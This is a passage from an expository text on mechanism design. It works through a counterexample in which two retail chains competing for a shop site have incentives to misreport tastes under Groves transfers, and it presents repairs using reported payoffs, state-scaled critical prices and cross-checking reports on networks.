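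In their application, the designer's objective includes a penalty term that uses the reported signals. If an agent's transfer also includes this penalty, its report affects the transfer directly, not just through the text, and the proof of honesty above no longer applies. Evidence about the user's reaction corrects only the parts of the transfer that the designer computes from that evidence.

Many other decisions have to be made before the evidence arrives. A shopping assistant has to recommend a product before anyone knows whether the customer will keep it, and a buyer has to choose a supplier before inspecting the goods. How well the transfers would work in such cases depends on whether the later evidence is good enough to determine the decision's value to everyone else, and on whether the agent whose report is in question can tamper with that evidence.

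## When payoffs depend on other agents' tastes

Data-driven VCG requires that no agent's payoff depend on another agent's tastes. Bergemann and colleagues show in an appendix that without this condition, lying can be profitable even if the designer observes the state exactly.

### A shop site and a rival's loyal customers

In their counterexample, a designer allocates one object, which is worth

$$u_1 = \theta_1\,\omega, \qquad u_2 = (\theta_2 - \theta_1)\,\omega$$

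to agents 1 and 2. An agent that doesn't get the object receives nothing. A stronger taste on agent 1's part therefore raises its own value and lowers agent 2's.

Suppose two retail chains want the same shop site, and $\omega$ is the number of people who will walk past it. Chain 1 would earn $\theta_1$ per passer-by, all of it from loyal customers. Chain 2 would earn $\theta_2$ per passer-by, minus the $\theta_1$ it would lose because those customers would refuse to shop there. Each chain knows its own $\theta_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, and its signal is a survey of the street. The designer counts the passers-by once the shop is open.

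The site is worth $\theta_1 E[\omega \mid s]$ to chain 1 and $(\theta_2 - \theta_1)E[\omega \mid s]$ to chain 2. Chain 1 should therefore get it if $2\theta_1 > \theta_2$, chain 2 should get it if $2\theta_1 < \theta_2$, and either may get it if the two sides are equal. The surveys don't affect the decision, because the expected number of passers-by multiplies both values.

Now compute the Groves transfer with $\omega$ observed and $h_1 = 0$. If chain 1 wins, chain 2 gets nothing and chain 1's transfer is zero. If chain 2 wins, chain 1 receives

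$$t_1 = (\theta'_2 - \theta'_1)\,\omega.$$

The count of passers-by is accurate, but the formula still contains chain 1's own report $\theta'_1$. Suppose chain 2 is honest. If chain 1 wins, it gets $\theta_1\omega$ whatever it reported. If it loses, it gets $(\theta_2 - \theta'_1)\omega$, which is largest when it reports 0. A report of 0 always loses when $\theta_2$ is positive, so chain 1 chooses between winning $\theta_1\omega$ and losing with a payoff of $\theta_2\omega$. Its best report is 0 whenever $\theta_1$ is below $\theta_2$.

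The table shows the results for $\theta_2 = 0.8$ and $E[\omega \mid s] = 0.5$. Chain 1's payoffs include its transfer, and the surplus is the site's actual value to the chain that gets it.

| $\theta_1$ | Efficient winner | Chain 1's payoff, honest | Chain 1's payoff, reporting 0 | Gain from the lie | Surplus, honest | Surplus after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Chain 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
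| 0.6 | Chain 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | Either | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | Chain 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With $\theta_1 = 0.6$, the lie causes chain 2 to get the site. The site is worth only 0.1 to chain 2, but the designer believes it is worth 0.4 and pays chain 1 accordingly. With $\theta_1 = 0.3$, chain 2 would have won anyway, so the lie only raises chain 1's transfer by 0.15. The gain comes from the same misvaluation term that spoiled the naive pivot transfer, but here the cause is a falsely reported taste rather than a falsely reported signal. The numbers would be the same if everyone knew from the start that $\omega$ was 0.5.

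### Ties, beliefs and pivot terms

Chain 1's incentive to lie doesn't depend on how the designer breaks ties. When $\theta_1 = 0.4$ and $\theta_2 = 0.8$, an honest chain 1 gets 0.2 whether it wins or loses the site, so its payoff is the same under a coin flip or a fixed order. Reporting 0 doubles that payoff. Lying also raises its payoff when tastes are well away from the tie.

Chain 1 doesn't need to know $\theta_2$ either. Suppose both tastes are uniform between 0 and 1, independent of each other and of the number of passers-by. Averaging over $\theta_2$, a report of $r \le \tfrac12$ gives chain 1

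$$E[\omega]\left[\tfrac12 + r\,(2\theta_1 - 1)\right].$$

This is a straight line in $r$, so chain 1 reports 0 if its taste is below one half, and otherwise reports at least one half, which guarantees that it wins. Honest reporting therefore isn't even a Bayesian equilibrium. If chain 2 reports honestly, $\theta_2$ no longer influences who gets the site, and the surplus averages 0.25 when the expected number of passers-by is 0.5. The efficient rule would produce about 0.29. A designer who gave the site to chain 1 without collecting any reports would also get 0.25.

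Chain 2 has no reason to lie as long as chain 1 is honest. If chain 2 loses, it receives chain 1's payoff, $\theta_1\omega$, which doesn't depend on $\theta_2$. Its report can therefore change its payoff only by changing the decision. If $\theta_1 = 0.3$, it expects 0.25 from winning and 0.15 from losing, and if $\theta_1 = 0.6$, it expects 0.10 and 0.30. In both cases it prefers the efficient decision.

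Adding a pivot term doesn't help. The term depends on what chain 2 would earn without chain 1, so the designer has to decide whether chain 1's loyal customers would disappear with it. If they would, chain 2 alone would earn $\theta_2\omega$. Subtracting this amount doesn't change chain 1's incentives, because chain 1's report doesn't affect it. If they would stay, chain 2 alone would earn $(\theta_2 - \theta'_1)\omega$. Chain 1 then pays this amount when it wins and nothing when it loses. The payment falls as its report $\theta'_1$ rises, so chain 1 wants to overstate its taste. With $\theta_1 = 0.3$, it can report 0.8, win a site worth 0.15 to it and pay nothing, which lowers the surplus from 0.25 to 0.15.

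The sign of the effect also matters. Suppose chain 1's popularity brought more people into chain 2's shop, making the site worth $(\theta_2 + \theta_1)\omega$ to chain 2. Chain 2 should then always get the site, and with $h_1 = 0$ chain 1 would report the highest possible taste.

### Paying chain 1 what chain 2 really earns

Bergemann and colleagues use the example to show where their mechanism stops working, and they don't work out a repair. But the efficient rule is clearly implementable here, in at least two ways.

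One option is to replace the computed payoff with the payoff that chain 2 experiences, as in Mezzetti's two-round mechanism. Mezzetti lets each agent's payoff depend on all agents' types, so the mechanism covers tastes as well as signals. If chain 2 gets the site, it earns $(\theta_2 - \theta_1)\omega$ and reports this figure, and chain 1 receives the same amount.

Chain 1 can still report a taste of 0, but the report doesn't change where its loyal customers shop. It now gets $\theta_1\omega$ if it wins the site and $(\theta_2 - \theta_1)\omega$ if chain 2 does, so it prefers the site exactly when $2\theta_1 > \theta_2$. With $\theta_1 = 0.6$, reporting truthfully gives it 0.30 and reporting 0 gives it 0.10. With $\theta_1 = 0.3$, reporting truthfully gives it 0.25, and any report that wins the site gives it 0.15. Chain 2 receives chain 1's reported payoff when chain 1 wins, so it also wants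 the efficient decision.

The designer doesn't need to count the passers-by, but chain 2 has to know what it earned. That assumption is reasonable for a shop, and the designer could inspect the accounts, which would answer the objection that chain 2 has no stake in the accuracy of its second report. The assumption is less reasonable for a painting whose owner enjoys it less because a rival admires it.

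With $h_1 = 0$, the designer pays the loser as much as the winner earns. It can recover some of this money if it also observes $\omega$. An honest chain 1's expected payoff is the larger of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2 - \theta_1$, times the expected number of passers-by. This is smallest at $\theta_1 = \theta_2/2$, so the designer can charge chain 1 a fee of $(\theta_2/2)\omega$ without making any honest type worse off than if it had stayed out. Chain 1 then pays $(\theta_2/2)\omega$ when it wins and receives $(\theta_2/2 - \theta_1)\omega$ when it loses. The second amount rewards chain 1 for having few loyal customers. That might be useful if chain 1 could choose how many to have, but truthful reporting doesn't require it.

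### Critical prices that move with the state

In the other repair, the loser receives no reward and pays nothing, and the winner makes a critical-value payment multiplied by the observed state. Chain 1 wins if its report is above $\theta_2/2$. At that taste, the site would be worth $(\theta_2/2)\omega$ to chain 1, so it pays that amount. Chain 2 wins if its report is above $2\theta_1$. At that taste, the site would be worth $(2\theta_1 - \theta_1)\omega$ to chain 2, so it pays $\theta_1\omega$.

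To check that chain 1 is honest, note that winning gives it

$$\left(\theta_1 - \tfrac12\theta_2\right)\omega,$$

which is positive exactly when it should win. Winning gives chain 2 $(\theta_2 - 2\theta_1)\omega$, which is also positive exactly when it should win. Neither chain can change its own price, so neither can gain by lying. With $\theta_2 = 0.8$ and an expected 0.5 passers-by, chain 1's price averages 0.20. If $\theta_1 = 0.6$, it gains 0.10 from the site. If $\theta_1 = 0.3$, it would lose 0.05 by winning, so it is content to let chain 2 have the site, and chain 2 pays 0.15 on average for something worth 0.25 to it.

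Critical values work here because single crossing holds. Chain 1's taste raises its own value and lowers chain 2's, while chain 2's taste affects only its own value. The counterexample therefore shows that the Groves formula fails with reported tastes, even when the designer knows the state, but not that the efficient rule can't be implemented.

With these prices, neither chain regrets its report after learning $\omega$, because $\omega$ scales its value and its price by the same factor. The buyer of the urn ticket, by contrast, could regret its report once the ball was drawn. Honesty is also optimal for chain 1 whatever chain 2 reports, since chain 1's value doesn't depend on $\theta_2$. But chain 2 can lose by reporting honestly if chain 1 misreports. If $\theta_1$ is 0.6 but chain 1 reports 0.35, an honest chain 2 with $\theta_2 = 0.8$ wins and pays $0.35\omega$ for a site worth $0.2\omega$.

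That trust matters more when every agent's taste affects every other agent. In an example from *Robust virtual implementation* (2009), each agent values a good at its own taste parameter plus $\gamma$ times the sum of the others'. This has the same form as the earlier auction with values $s_i + 0.5\,s_j$, but with tastes in place of signals, so critical values work if $\gamma$ is no larger than 1. When $\gamma$ is large, however, agents with different tastes can have good reasons to act alike in any mechanism, depending on their beliefs about the others. A designer who knows nothing about those beliefs then can't rely on agents' choices to tell their tastes apart.

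The price is proportional to $\omega$, so an unbiased estimate of $\omega$ is enough. But suppose the counter misses one passer-by in five and the designer doesn't correct for this. When $\theta_2 = 0.8$, chain 1 then pays $0.32\omega$ instead of $0.4\omega$. A chain with $\theta_1 = 0.35$ should lose, but it can report 0.5, win the site and gain $0.03\omega$. Dividing the count by 0.8 corrects the bias.

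### Why an estimate from the surveys won't do

Skipping the count and charging $(\theta_2/2)\,E[\omega \mid s']$ based on the reported surveys brings back the old problem, because chain 1's own survey is part of $s'$. Suppose that, given chain 2's survey, the expected number of passers-by is 0.5 if chain 1's survey is good and 0.3 if it is bad. If chain 1 has a good survey but reports a bad one, its price falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

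- If $\theta_1 = 0.6$, chain 1 wins anyway, and the lie saves it 0.08.
- If $\theta_1 = 0.3$, chain 1 also overstates its taste, and wins a site worth 0.15 to it for 0.12. The surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

The designer could ignore chain 1's survey and use only chain 2's, but the price would then be the same whether chain 1's survey was good or bad. As in the advertising example, no single price works, because the price would have to be 0.20 after a good survey and 0.12 after a bad one.

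Here the designer needs evidence about the state unless it collects payoff reports, and it must use that evidence in a formula other than the Groves formula.

### When the effect on the rival is a separate secret

Critical prices work in the counterexample because one number, $\theta_1$, determines both what chain 1 would earn and what it would cost chain 2. If only some of chain 1's customers were loyal, chain 1 would still earn $\theta_1$ per passer-by, but its loyal customers would cost chain 2 a different amount, $\lambda_1$, which chain 1 also knows privately. The site would then be worth $(\theta_2 - \lambda_1)\omega$ to chain 2, and chain 1 should get it if $\theta_1 + \lambda_1 > \theta_2$.

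Let $\theta_2 = 0.8$ and consider two types of chain 1, both with $\theta_1 = 0.5$. One has $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and should lose, and the other has $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and should win. Both would earn $0.5\omega$ from the site and face the same price, so they have no reason to behave differently, even if $\omega$ is observed exactly.

Reported payoffs still work. If chain 1 loses, it receives $0.7\omega$ when $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $0.3\omega$ when $\lambda_1 = 0.5$. It compares these amounts with the $0.5\omega$ it would earn from the site, and makes the efficient choice both times.

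Transfers based on reported payoffs also work when single crossing fails. In another of Mezzetti's examples, only agent 1 knows how much oil, $q$, a tract holds, and the tract is worth $2q$ to agent 1 and $4q - 2$ to agent 2. Agent 1 should get it if $q < 1$. No price achieves this, because more oil raises the tract's value more for agent 2 than for agent 1. But if agent 1 receives agent 2's reported payoff whenever agent 2 gets the tract, then when $q = 0.5$ agent 1 gets 1 from taking the tract and 0 from letting agent 2 have it, and when $q = 1.5$ it gets 3 and 4.

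In that example, agent 2 can fund the transfer by paying $4q' - 2$ for the tract, where $q'$ is agent 1's report. If both agents are honest, this equals what agent 1 receives, so the transfers sum to zero and both agents are willing to take part. If agent 1 lies about $q$, the two amounts differ, and someone else has to cover the shortfall or keep the surplus. The method also requires that agent 2 have nothing private to report at the start. Chain 2 knows its own $\theta_2$, and it would understate $\theta_2$ if it had to pay the full value that the designer computed from its report.

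The table lists what each transfer to chain 1 requires. In the second row, the designer learns how many of chain 1's customers stay away from chain 2's shop, for example from a survey of shoppers after the opening.

| Transfer to chain 1 | What someone must observe after the decision | Honest if $\theta_1$ is also the cost to chain 2? | Honest if the cost is a separate secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
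| Groves, with reported tastes | $\omega$ | No | No |
| Groves, with the true cost to chain 2 | $\omega$ and that cost | Yes | Yes |
| Groves, with reported payoffs | Each chain's payoff from the site, if it gets it | Yes | Yes |
| Critical price times $\omega$ | $\omega$, or an unbiased estimate | Yes | No |
| Critical price times $E[\omega \mid s']$ | Nothing | No | No |

The second row is McLean and Postlewaite's relabelling, which turns a payoff that depends on another agent's type into one that depends on a state. If the state includes chain 1's effect on chain 2, data-driven VCG works again, but the designer has to observe that effect as well as the passers-by.

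### Asking others who know the taste

A designer who can't observe an agent's tastes may be able to learn them from another agent who knows them. Makihara (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, studies a manager who wants to promote the most productive member of a team without using money. Each person knows their own productivity and that of the colleagues they are linked to. If person $i$ gets the promotion, it is worth their productivity, $v_i$, to them. If $j$ gets it instead, $i$ receives $\alpha_i v_j$, with $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, because a more productive recipient benefits the whole team.

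Here too, payoffs depend on other people's private characteristics. Suppose $\alpha_i = 0.5$, $v_i = 0.6$ and the best colleague has $v_j = 0.8$. Person $i$ gets 0.4 by reporting honestly and 0.6 by claiming a productivity of 0.9 and getting promoted. If nobody else knows $v_i$, the manager can't punish this claim without also punishing someone whose productivity really is 0.9.

But if at least one colleague knows $v_i$, the manager can compare that colleague's report with person $i$'s and promote nobody when they conflict. Person $i$ would then get nothing by lying, so honesty is an ex-post equilibrium. Makihara proves that an efficient rule has such an equilibrium exactly when everyone is linked to at least one other person.

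At least two people must be linked to everyone else for the best person to win in every equilibrium, whatever the team members believe about one another. A person without a link to everyone may believe that a colleague they can't observe is the best. Any message that gets that colleague promoted is then as good for them as the truth, so false messages can remain in equilibrium. Two people who are linked to everyone can also observe each other, which lets the manager compare their reports. One person linked to everyone is enough if people avoid weakly dominated strategies.

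A supplier that sells to both retail chains could play a similar role for the shop site. It might know how many loyal customers chain 1 has, so the designer could ask both the supplier and chain 1 and leave the site empty if their answers conflict. Chain 1 would then gain nothing by reporting 0, and the Groves transfer with $\omega$ observed would work. But the supplier has no stake in the site, so it has no reason of its own to be honest, and chain 1 has a reason to bribe it.
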